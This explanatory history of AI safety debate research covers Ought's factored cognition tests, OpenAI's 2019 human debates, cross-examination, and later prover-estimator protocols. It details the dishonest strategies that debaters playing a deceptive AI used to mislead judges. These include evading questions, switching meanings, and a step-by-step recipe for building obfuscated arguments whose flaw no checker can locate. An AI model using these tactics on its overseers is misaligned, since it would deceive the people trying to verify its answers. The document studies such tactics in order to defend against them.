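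Ought kept the idea of small steps after the change but gave them a somewhat different purpose. It did not present the change as a judgment on the earlier experiments. By 2022 its staff were arguing that a system made of small models with separate jobs is easier to check than one trained as a whole on its final answers. To find out whether a medical trial used a placebo, for instance, Elicit could ask a model about each paragraph of the paper separately and show the relevant phrases.

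### Can people pass on understanding in pieces?

The experiments did not settle Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement over whether workers who never see a whole problem can together make up for each one's lack of understanding.

The argument against splitting up reasoning is that people working on hard problems rarely know at the outset which questions to ask. Each answer changes what they ask next, and they often have to try answering a question to discover that it was the wrong one. A worker with an hour can go through this cycle only a few times. Asking a colleague for the right question doesn't help much if finding it is most of the work. Suppose that every answer increases a person's understanding by 10%. Ten answers would multiply it by 2.6, and a hundred would multiply it by almost 14,000. If understanding compounds in anything like this way, a series of people who each start from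 nothing will not catch up with one person who keeps going.

Each worker also has to write down what they learned for the next worker to read. Some skills, such as a chess player's sense of a good position, come only from seeing many examples, and nobody can put them in a message. A worker may also discover something crucial to the overall problem but leave it out because it was not part of the question they received.

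The reply is that all extended thought already comes in pieces. To multiply 23 by 14, most people need several steps, such as multiplying 20 by 14 and 3 by 14 and then adding the results. Longer thinking consists of many such steps, each building on earlier ones. Someone who returns to a project after a month depends on their old notes much as a relay player depends on a stranger's. If one person can reach deep understanding through a series of small steps, then dividing the work cannot by itself prevent a group from doing so.

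This is correct but incomplete, because a person carries much more from one step to the next than they would write down. The disagreement is about how much of that fits into messages. In a small example from Ought's tests with film reviews, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotes included "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate. Anyone who read the review would have known this, but the clues were scattered through perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and the rebuttal was limited to 200. Ought expected bigger trees and rebuttals in the form of claims to help with such cases, but did not go on to test either.

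In principle, any computation can be done by passing messages. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, wrote a program that records how a person handles each kind of question and does the same when that kind comes up again. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. After he had worked through two short expressions, the program could evaluate every other one by itself. But Elkins was following a procedure that computer scientists had long since worked out, whereas Yudkowsky had doubted that workers could invent one.

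The objection is weaker against factored evaluation and debate, in which experts who already understand the problem decide how to divide it. The judge only has to follow the argument, which usually takes less understanding than finding it. But a dishonest expert can choose a misleading division, as in the argument about the film China had banned.

A direct test would give people half an hour each to work on the hardest exercise in a textbook none of them had read. Solving it would be strong evidence for factored cognition, but failure would be much harder to interpret, because amplification would use far more workers than anyone could hire, and nearly all of them would be automated.

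## OpenAI's debates between people, 2019

Reflection-Humans, a group within OpenAI's Reflection team, ran the company's experiments with human debaters in the second half of 2019. Its main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang. Contractors took part in the debates.

Human experts stood in for superhuman AI systems, and judges for the people who would have to supervise them. If a set of rules leads physicists to give helpful answers to laypeople, similar rules might work for training a system whose answers nobody can check. If the rules fail with physicists, they will probably fail with stronger debaters too. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that success would prove less than failure, because rules that worked against every dishonest human might still fail against a dishonest superhuman system. Barnes told Filan that she did not expect strong assurance but hoped at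 least for principled arguments that a given rule excludes a whole class of dishonest strategies.

She had once thought debate unpromising, "given how dismal political debate is". She changed her mind because, as far as she could see, people had not tried very hard to design debates that favour the truth.

### From crowd workers to a 90% target

The group started with free-text debates. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one, in alternating statements of up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to collect many verdicts from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was how often workers chose the right answer before reading anything about the question. The harder one was how often they chose it after reading a single explanation for either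 the right or the wrong answer. The researchers had to beat the second baseline to show that hearing both sides was better than hearing one.

The workers who judged the debates tried to finish as fast as possible, even after the researchers had screened them for ability. The researchers also suspected that judges needed to interact with the debaters. They switched to very smart, motivated judges who could do this and who spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

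The group then stopped comparing debates with baselines and instead aimed for judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. It also wanted participants and experimenters to come away feeling that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. In theory, the dishonest side always is, because its argument contains a flaw that the honest debater can attack. But a format could beat a baseline without showing this disadvantage. For example, one that raised accuracy from 55% to 65% might be a clear improvement, while liars still won more than a third of the debates. Checking whether accuracy was anywhere near 90% was also quicker than measuring a small improvement, and the group had become convinced that its current format was nowhere near that target.

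From then on the researchers mostly debated among themselves. When a debate failed, they tried to isolate the problem and write a rule against it. If a format seemed reliable, they planned to attack it with harder questions, more debates, outside testers and perhaps a bounty. They were also prepared for a negative result, ideally a precise problem showing why debate cannot work for some kinds of question.

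This method is much better at finding flaws than at showing that a repair works. One clear example proves that a loophole exists, but a few people failing to find one in rules they wrote themselves is only weak evidence that there is none. Barnes and colleagues report no success rate for any version of the rules, and no comparison of debates with and without a given rule. Barnes played both sides in at least one debate, and she told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what she had been doing.

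### Finding questions worth debating

Like Ought, the group tried questions about texts that only the debaters could read in full, but it settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. These require concepts that are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge, a difficulty debate would have to overcome. One puzzle asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts.

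A good question had to mislead smart, attentive judges but have one right answer that the debaters understood. It also could not have a simple, decisive argument for that answer. The researchers avoided questions that needed much formal mathematics because they were fairly confident that debate would work on such questions.

Many puzzles failed these tests. One was about the strange behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs. Videos show what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation for it. With other puzzles, someone preparing the dishonest case found that the question was underspecified and the supposedly wrong answer was quite reasonable.

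### Evasion and control of the narrative

The first failure was that debaters evaded questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and asked a question of their own. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections a debater had answered, and both sides often ended up repeating their most persuasive point in slightly different words.

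A more careful judge would not have solved this problem. Barnes explained to Filan that a layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters know which mistake is real, so the rules should use that knowledge.

The dishonest debater could also control the debate by dividing the problem up in a misleading way. Each claim might be true, yet together the claims led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who only attacked this kind of case seemed to do worse than those who presented their own. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, was concerned about a similar imbalance between attack and defence in American policy debate, a competitive form of student debating.

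The group responded by having both sides write at the same time, present a case and attack the other's. By the end of 2019, a round went as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Each supports their position with two to four short claims, all within 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. An objection can target one claim or the way the claims fit together.
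3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections they face. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. If any objection is still in dispute, the debaters start a new round about one of them.
5. If none is in dispute, or the debate has reached its limit on rounds, the judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Whoever wins this round wins the whole debate.

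The fourth step, recursion, makes it hard to change the subject because the debate comes to depend on one narrow disagreement. To be conservative, the group let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. In a later version that Barnes described to Filan, either debater could choose but had to give up a small part of their score to do so. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can follow it to the end and win the points back, while a liar who keeps giving up points to search an honest argument for mistakes never recovers them. Without this penalty, a liar could force a draw in every debate by steering it towards an obscure question that nobody could settle.

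The researchers told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A judge could then accept anything both sides agreed on, and decide the debate as soon as one side was caught in a lie. The assumption will often be false in training, but honesty is still the best strategy if it wins more than half its debates against every dishonest strategy, however the judge handles debates between two liars. Training may not find that strategy, because two systems that both begin by lying may get no reward for lying slightly less. A reader of the group's account suggested that the more frequent liar would usually be caught first, which would give the systems some incentive to lie less.

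### What "the iceberg's displacement" means

Recursion made ambiguity a more serious problem. Debaters could not define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, and a round about one small claim left out much of the context that would have clarified it.

Suppose the dishonest debater, Alice, argues that X is true and that X implies Y. X has two reasonable meanings. Under the first, it is true but does not imply Y, and under the second, it implies Y but is false. If the honest debater, Bob, disputes that X is true, Alice adopts the first meaning. If he disputes that X implies Y, she adopts the second. This is close to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone argues for a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged.

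In one of the physics debates, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floated in a tub of water. When the air escapes, the water level stays practically the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg would sink lower and displace more water, so the water would spill over.

An example with invented numbers shows where the argument goes wrong. The iceberg weighs 90 kilograms, so it displaces 90 litres of water. At first, 80 of the 90 litres below the waterline are ice and 10 are air. Once the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg settles until 90 litres of ice are below the waterline. "The iceberg's displacement" therefore rises from 80 to 90 litres if the phrase means only the submerged ice, but stays at 90 if it includes the air.

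Alice needs both meanings. If Bob denies that the displacement increased, she talks about the ice. If he denies that the increase would make the water spill over, she talks about everything below the waterline. Bob can point out the switch, but he has few characters to do it in, and the judge has to compare two parts of the argument to see that he is right. Barnes and colleagues found that pointing out the switch did not work reliably. They listed several other ambiguities in the same phrase, such as whether it includes the air that the iceberg displaces. The judge cannot simply penalize vague language, because the honest debater has to use it too.

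### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes first considered making debaters list every claim they would need, before the debate began, and letting them refer only to claims on the list. But no list could cover everything an opponent might ask, especially one looking for gaps. She discussed this with Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and suggested putting the question to an earlier version of the debater that did not know what had happened since.

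In what the group called cross-examination, a debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier and asks about it. A copy of the opponent from just after it wrote those words answers. The question and the answer can each be at most 200 characters. The debater can ask perhaps ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until a debater quotes from it. Developers can make an AI system's earlier copies available for questioning by saving one at each stage.

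In the iceberg debate, Bob asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers ice and air or only ice. The copy does not know which step Bob wants to attack, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning:

- If it says only ice, Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling. More ice below the waterline does not mean that more water has been displaced in total.
- If it says ice and air, Bob attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower. The air does not sink but escapes, and the total displacement stays at 90 litres.
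- If it gives different answers when he repeats the question, he shows the judge the contradiction.
- If it refuses to choose, he rephrases the question, then quotes the refusals as evidence of evasion.

The same trick can appear in a debate about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four, and she has counted 5 twice. Bob asks an earlier copy of Alice to define "between". If it means greater than 5, the only prime in the second range is 7, so her count of two is wrong. If it includes 5, the ranges overlap, and Bob can object to adding the two counts.

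Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but did not say how many they had tried or how often it helped. They suspected that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

Bob also has to predict how the copy will answer in order to attack the right step. The researchers assumed that the debaters would be copies of one model and that each would know everything the other knew. A reader objected that a debater with limited time would study its own position and neglect its opponent's. In reply, someone proposed that the debaters share their internal computations as well as their training, almost like one model consulted twice, but said the details were uncertain.

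Another reason training might be unstable is that each debater would benefit from agreeing with its own earlier copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose unless they make the same move but cannot coordinate in secret. They thought this game had no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies in which neither side would gain by switching.

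Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the term "cross-examination", but for the method in their proof, in which nobody questions an earlier copy.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

The original game of Irving and colleagues can settle only problems in PSPACE. Its halving argument works because the program uses little memory, so Alice can write out the memory's full contents at the halfway point.

Now suppose the memory is too large for the judge to read. Alice can only describe its contents vaguely, and her description has the same weakness as "the iceberg's displacement". Bob can still find the faulty half in the first round. The correct halfway contents must differ somewhere from any contents that lead to Alice's false result, so he asks her about one bit where they differ, and her answer tells him which half to attack. A round later, however, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch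 are all vague. Exponentially many possible middles may fit some version of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some version of the end, even if none fits both. Bob then cannot find the faulty half with any practical number of questions.

Cross-examination lets Bob ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate about any single bit of the memory at any step. If the copy favours one answer for each bit, those answers form a full record of the computation, even though Alice never wrote one down. Her result is false, so the record must contain an error. Bob repeatedly halves the range of steps containing the error until he reaches a single step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If Alice keeps to her record, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If she changes a bit, Bob asks the original copy about it several times and will very probably get an answthat contradicts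 hers.

With this rule, debate can decide any problem in NEXP, a larger counterpart of NP in which the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. No judge could read such a proof, but cross-examination can still force a debater to answer consistently with one. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger. A similar idea underlies the established theorem that a verifier can check any claim in NEXP by questioning two all-powerful provers who cannot communicate, much as a detective learns more from two suspects by questioning them in separate rooms.

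A July 2020 forum post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, ranks several training proposals in this way. It places debate at PSPACE, one form of amplification at EXP (problems solvable in exponential time), and debate with cross-examination higher still, at NEXP. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, an earlier post from the same month, explains the condition behind such rankings. A person with limited time, even one who can't check the answers, must have a strategy that would justify trusting the model's answer to every problem in the class, provided they know that the model is playing optimally.

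In the comments on that earlier post, one reader argued that safety arguments about optimal play do not apply to real systems, because nobody can build a machine that plays optimally on problems this hard. Another replied that it is still useful to know what would happen under optimal play. That is a good reason to prefer rules that pass the theoretical test, but passing it does not show that a trained system will be honest. Barnes herself told Filan that assuming computationally unbounded debaters was "totally unreasonable".

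### Replacing copies with people

Since nobody can copy a human debater, the group devised two substitutes. One was backtracking. If Alice answers a question about an earlier statement in a way Bob did not expect, the debaters return to the round in which she made that statement, she confirms her answer, and they replay the debate from there. If they finish a debate without backtracking, each has correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as making both commit in advance. The method depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep backtracking. In principle, the replays could take exponentially long.

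The other substitute used teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while their partners debate and write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, he can challenge her answer. Alice's partner returns, reads the debate and notes only up to the statement in question, and also answers. Bob's partner then reads the whole debate and guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins.

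The group published the rules without having tested the team version. A reader noticed that a blind guess is right half the time. Anyone whose chance of persuading the judge has fallen below 50% should therefore challenge an answer, even with no reason to suspect it.

One of several remaining problems with the judges was how they were told to treat concessions. When a debate ended with no objections in dispute, the researchers told the judge to assume that any conceded objection would probably have succeeded. They were fairly sure this assumption was wrong. A liar with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection with better odds than that, and an honest debater should challenge it only if doing so improves their own chances. A concession may therefore be tactical, and only weak evidence that the objection was right.

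The group had also assumed that judges would follow their instructions, but Barnes told Filan that debaters might persuade them not to. In American policy debate, teams sometimes argue that the judge has an ethical duty to vote for them, whatever the answer to the question.

None of these rules helped when an argument was so large or confusing that the honest debater knew it was wrong but could not find the mistake. The researchers had already seen this problem in their physics debates, and they tried to solve it next.

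## The obfuscated arguments problem, 2020, and attempts to solve it

An obfuscated argument is a long argument that supports a false conclusion and contains an error neither debater can locate. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often construct such arguments, and said they had no remedy.

The honest debater can tell the judge only that the conclusion is false and that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, one debater defends a complicated argument, the other insists it has a hidden flaw, and almost any step the judge checks will be correct.

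### A number with hidden factors

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its makers produced by multiplying two secret primes. Nobody could factor it in 2020, but a computer can quickly show that it isn't prime. One test uses Fermat's discovery that if p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that its factors are 3 and 5.

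Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob, the honest debater, says yes and offers a test of this kind, with a proof that it is reliable. Alice says no. She picks a number X such that a factor seems equally likely on either side of it, then claims that there is no factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he could always tell which half of a range contained the smaller factor, he could factor RSA-2048 in about 1,024 halvings.

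In the debate about counting primes, Bob could always find the half with the wrong count because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, but without that power he has to guess which half is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular argument would make debate fail. Bob could explain that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring. Alice's failure to find a mistake in his argument would then be much stronger evidence than his failure to find one in hers. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about physics questions, where the honest and dishonest arguments looked alike.

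### How to build one

A debater, Alice, can build an obfuscated argument by taking the answer she has to defend and picking a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough to support her answer if the judge accepts it. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends each of those claims in the same way. Eventually she is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to argue her case easily.

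Formal logic shows how this hides the error. Let F be the false claim, and let A be a statement that seems to both debaters equally likely to be true or false. Alice claims that A is true and that A implies F. "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. So if A is true, her second claim is false, and if A is false, her first claim is false.

To defend A, she picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims both that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. She splits "A implies F" the same way, using a third statement. She now has four claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting she has 1,024 claims, and Bob can only say that each has about a 0.1% chance of being false.

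If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who can only check steps at random will miss the flaw 90% of the time after 100 different checks. A judge who initially thought the argument equally likely to be sound or flawed would still give it a 47% chance of being flawed after those 100 checks found nothing. To become 90% confident that it is sound, the judge would need to check 889 steps without finding a flaw. If a false argument had to contain 100 flaws, about 22 checks would find at least one 90% of the time.

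Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking could expose it as wrong, either because it is short enough or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. A judge could reject all other arguments, but honest debaters often need them. They published two honest physics arguments that each ran to about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If each of 30 independent steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 74%.

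The researchers also considered whether obfuscated arguments might be recognizable because they don't match the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. But an honest expert may have reached the answer by intuition, and would then have to give the judge a different and much longer argument. A reader suggested holding a separate debate about whether the argument looked suspicious. The reply was that an expert with years of experience solving physics problems may distrust an approach only because it feels messy, and debate conveys that kind of knowledge poorly.

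As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. However, the evidence consists of examples made by the people who discovered the problem. When a reader asked if they had tested whether other experts could find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". Without that test, it is hard to say how often an equally capable opponent would fail to find them.

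### From NEXP down to MA

In an analogy with complexity theory, debate could settle any problem in PSPACE, and with cross-examination any problem in NEXP, but only if the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected such debaters. They had hoped that a trained system could use its compact representation of a problem to navigate an argument too long for anyone to write out, and show the judge only the parts that mattered. They now considered this "overly optimistic". In the same analogy, if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

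MA is short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, gives Arthur a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random choices. If the claim is true, some proof must convince him more than two thirds of the time, and if it is false, every proof must convince him less than one third of the time. MA is therefore like NP, except that the checker can use randomness and occasionally make mistakes. NEXP, by contrast, allows exponentially long proofs.

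A reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and quote from each other's during the debate. The reply was that this would work and was close to how people would probably run debates in practice, but that it would not get beyond the complexity class MA because the time needed grows with the length of the whole argument.

The loss mattered because the aim was to learn anything a model knows. Experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument that makes a layperson equally confident through steps the layperson can check. The experts may be using unfamiliar concepts that they trust from experience. Barnes and Christiano believed many important decisions were like this. Christiano later turned to other ways of eliciting what models know.

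They thought the problem might limit iterated amplification too. There, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting a question that includes subquestions the model cannot answer. For example, a person might ask whether RSA-2048 has a factor below X and whether it has one above X, and conclude that the number is prime if the model answers no to both. Nobody can tell such a tree of questions from a good one without working through all of it. An opponent with a reason to attack the answer cannot find the mistake either. A longer post on amplification was planned, but a reader who later looked for it could not find it.

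### Irving's black swan

Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. In his April 2019 slides, Irving called it the difference between evidence of absence and absence of evidence, using his example in which Alice denies that black swans exist and Bob can't find one.

In the complexity-theory version of debate, Alice wins if Bob cannot produce a counterexample, because he has unlimited power and would have found one if it existed. With real debaters, Bob's failure is good evidence only if he is capable enough to find a counterexample when one exists. He can sometimes use facts available to everyone, such as that the world is large and swans are small, to argue about whether he could have found one. Irving thought that in general no such argument exists, because the answer depends on how capable Bob is.

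An obfuscated argument creates the same difficulty, with an error in Alice's argument instead of a black swan. Irving had presented the difficulty as arising with some questions. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that people could create it deliberately, in ordinary language, for many questions.

Besides training on easy problems and extending the search, Irving had suggested debating whether the answer could be found, though he thought this would work only sometimes. He also suggested comparing similar problems. If Bob can solve one problem but not another much like it, his failure is some evidence that the second has no solution. Researchers returned to a version of this idea in 2024.

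### Writing out the whole argument

The first formal reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), avoided the problem by giving up recursion. It presented debates in which neither the honest debater nor the judge has to do an impractical amount of work. It treated human judgment as an oracle, which answers any single question in one step. The debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge has to consult actual people.

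In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest side needs only slightly more than T steps of work, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. The theorem also covers answers that Alice finds for herself, if she can write out an argument that people could check in full.

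This prevents obfuscation because every written step is simple enough for Bob to check. To claim that RSA-2048 has no factors, Alice could no longer simply assert that there are none below X. She would have to write out the divisions that rule them out, which are far too numerous to write.

Human judgments also vary, so the researchers extended the method to questions that get a "yes" only with some probability. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. She predicts that three quarters of people would agree that the flaw is clear. If Bob challenges her, the judge asks people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

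The theorem for this version also requires that small changes in human answers have a limited effect on the result. If every human answer becomes at most one percentage point more or less likely, the probability of the final answer may change by no more than K points. The number of human judgments grows with K², so for an argument of a million steps, the method saves work only if K is well below 1,000. Because the constants are also large, the published protocol would sample human judgment on the disputed step about 20 million times even with K equal to 1, although tighter proofs might reduce this. The theorem guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, though repeating the debate can raise this.

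These debates reduce how much people have to check in arguments they could in principle check in full, but they do not restore debate's ability to handle problems beyond MA, which Barnes and Christiano had lost. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether another design could let an honest debater win efficiently without a complete argument that people can check.

### Setting the opponent a problem

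In June 2024, Brown-Cohen and Irving examined why writing everything out might be impractical. Their paper *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds a second oracle to represent what the debaters have learned in training. It can answer questions that people can't, but it sometimes answers "I don't know". A model might use such knowledge to solve a problem in a few steps, even when a solution that people can check is as long as the model's entire training data.

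Suppose a model's answer takes 1,000 steps, and each would take a million steps to explain to a person. A full explanation would have a billion steps. If Alice instead writes out the 1,000 steps and explains only the one Bob chooses, she writes roughly a million steps.

The saving disappears if the second oracle doesn't know the answers to the questions in Alice's 1,000 steps. Alice can make up answers, all but one of them correct, without knowing which one is wrong. Bob can't tell which step to attack, so he has to examine the explanations of all 1,000 steps.

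Brown-Cohen and Irving explored letting Bob show that Alice is only pretending to know. With RSA numbers, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows the factors, so he can catch her if she claims to know that a range contains no factors when it contains one of them. They call his secret knowledge a trapdoor. The method works only if Bob can create problems with trapdoors and Alice can't tell these problems from the ones that come up in the debate.

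They found that this is not always possible. A cryptographic hash function scrambles an input into an output that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the problem is to find an input that gives a certain output, Bob can choose an input, compute the output and give Alice only the output. But if the problem fixes the required output in advance, as the proof-of-work puzzles behind some digital currencies do, Bob can't work backwards from an input he chose, and finding even one solved example is hard.

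A reader also pointed out that the copy of Alice could say it didn't know. The reply conceded that Bob would have to show his problem was as hard as hers, and that nobody had found a useful way to formalize this. It added that a better protocol was coming.

### Estimating instead of refuting

In April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still listed obfuscated arguments as an area of active research. The promised protocol appeared two months later. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave Bob a way to win without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides up the argument as before, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely her claims are to be true. After Bob has given an estimate for the main claim, each round works as follows:

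1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. If these new estimates imply a different probability for the current claim, Alice gains when the change is in the direction she predicted and loses when it is in the other direction.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

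In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates. The stakes rise with each round, so an honest Alice who exposes Bob late in the debate recovers more than she lost earlier.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that one subclaim is false, but that it is equally likely to be any of the ten, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, and the judge settles whether the subclaim is true. She gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so she gains nothing on average, and Bob avoids defeat because he stated his uncertainty accurately.

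The theorem extends this to any strategy Alice might use. Bob can always reply in a way that makes lying lower her average reward, and his reply needs only a limited multiple of her computing power. An honest Alice can secure a minimum reward against any Bob if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable. If Alice must commit to a strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can, her best strategy is to answer almost every question correctly. The guarantee concerns average rewards in training, so the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate.

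Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the main claim. It is measured by a number, ρ: if each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the main claim may have at most a ρ% chance of changing. When all ten subclaims must be true, ρ is 10. Bob can then lie about a true claim by saying that one subclaim is false but it's unknown which. His error of 100 percentage points about the main claim shrinks to 10 points on each subclaim, and to a tenth of a point after two more levels.

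Bob has less room to deny a claim through small errors when it rests on many pieces of evidence. Suppose that 20 of 30 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most do. To deny this, Bob has to cast enough doubt on the 20 to bring them down to 15, so he must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about at least one study. Here ρ is 4, but it would be 30 if all 30 studies had to hold up. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels, so three levels take about 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 27,000 when ρ is 30.

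If Alice can find only an unstable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this errs on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot tell true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a language that a computer can check, and use prover–estimator debate for claims based on uncertain evidence.

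The proof leaves two practical difficulties. First, the computing power Bob needs includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and 10²⁷ for 30, so Alice would have to spread the drug studies over several levels. Second, the proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the truth, which nobody could do for the hard questions that debate is meant to answer, so training would have to find the strategy some other way.

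The main theorem in the first version contained an error that came from how the researchers had defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and are co-authors of the July 2026 revision. The corrected theorem still covers only questions where the right answer, whichever it is, has a checkable proof of polynomial length. The debaters can avoid writing out the whole proof, but the theorem does not restore debate's reach to all of PSPACE.

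### How much should this change people's minds?

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the first version of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, where Barnes commented on it. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She also found the paper's title somewhat misleading and expected the next version to change it, but the 2026 revision kept it.

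Jacob Pfau, another researcher working on debate, asked why. He thought most people who knew about the problem should change their views significantly on learning that it threatened only completeness, the guarantee that an honest debater can win with a true answer. Soundness, the guarantee that debaters gain nothing by defending a false answer, would still hold. He wondered whether Barnes had already known this, or whether she thought Bob's strategy would be too demanding in practice.

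Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness, since a judge can easily achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had given. When Thomas Kwa asked which claims might lack a stable argument, she pointed to any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

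Pfau's point matters for safety because the theorem explains precisely why a dishonest system would gain nothing from obfuscation. Barnes's point affects whether anyone would use the method. The 2020 difficulty arose because honest physics arguments were also long and fragile. A protocol that rejects such arguments cannot reward a system for many of its correct answers, so developers would have a reason to choose a less safe method that can reward them.

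The soundness guarantee also assumes that Alice and Bob have the same knowledge. The commenter Gurkenglas asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the debaters were meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that the result would not hold if Alice were much stronger or very different.

Barnes was less certain than she had been in 2020 that the problem would be common. She thought her recipe might fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organized. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have done better with several independent lines of evidence. A protocol might also be able to detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to know which part would contain a flaw. For example, an expert can quickly see that a proposed lemma is wrong, but has no similar intuition about where a large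 number's factors lie.

Only experiments can show which of these hopes is realistic. Irving wrote that the experiments on scalable oversight since the original work had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He wanted researchers to run more debates between people and to build datasets designed to provoke the problem. Barnes favoured well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate and reach the right answer very reliably, a standard like the one her group had set itself in 2019. Aiming instead for small improvements over a baseline pushes researchers towards many low-effort, shallow debates.

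Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, with only the debaters able to see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. The question is a good test of whether honest debaters can find stable arguments, because it is unclear what independent evidence about a textbook's natural choice would look like.

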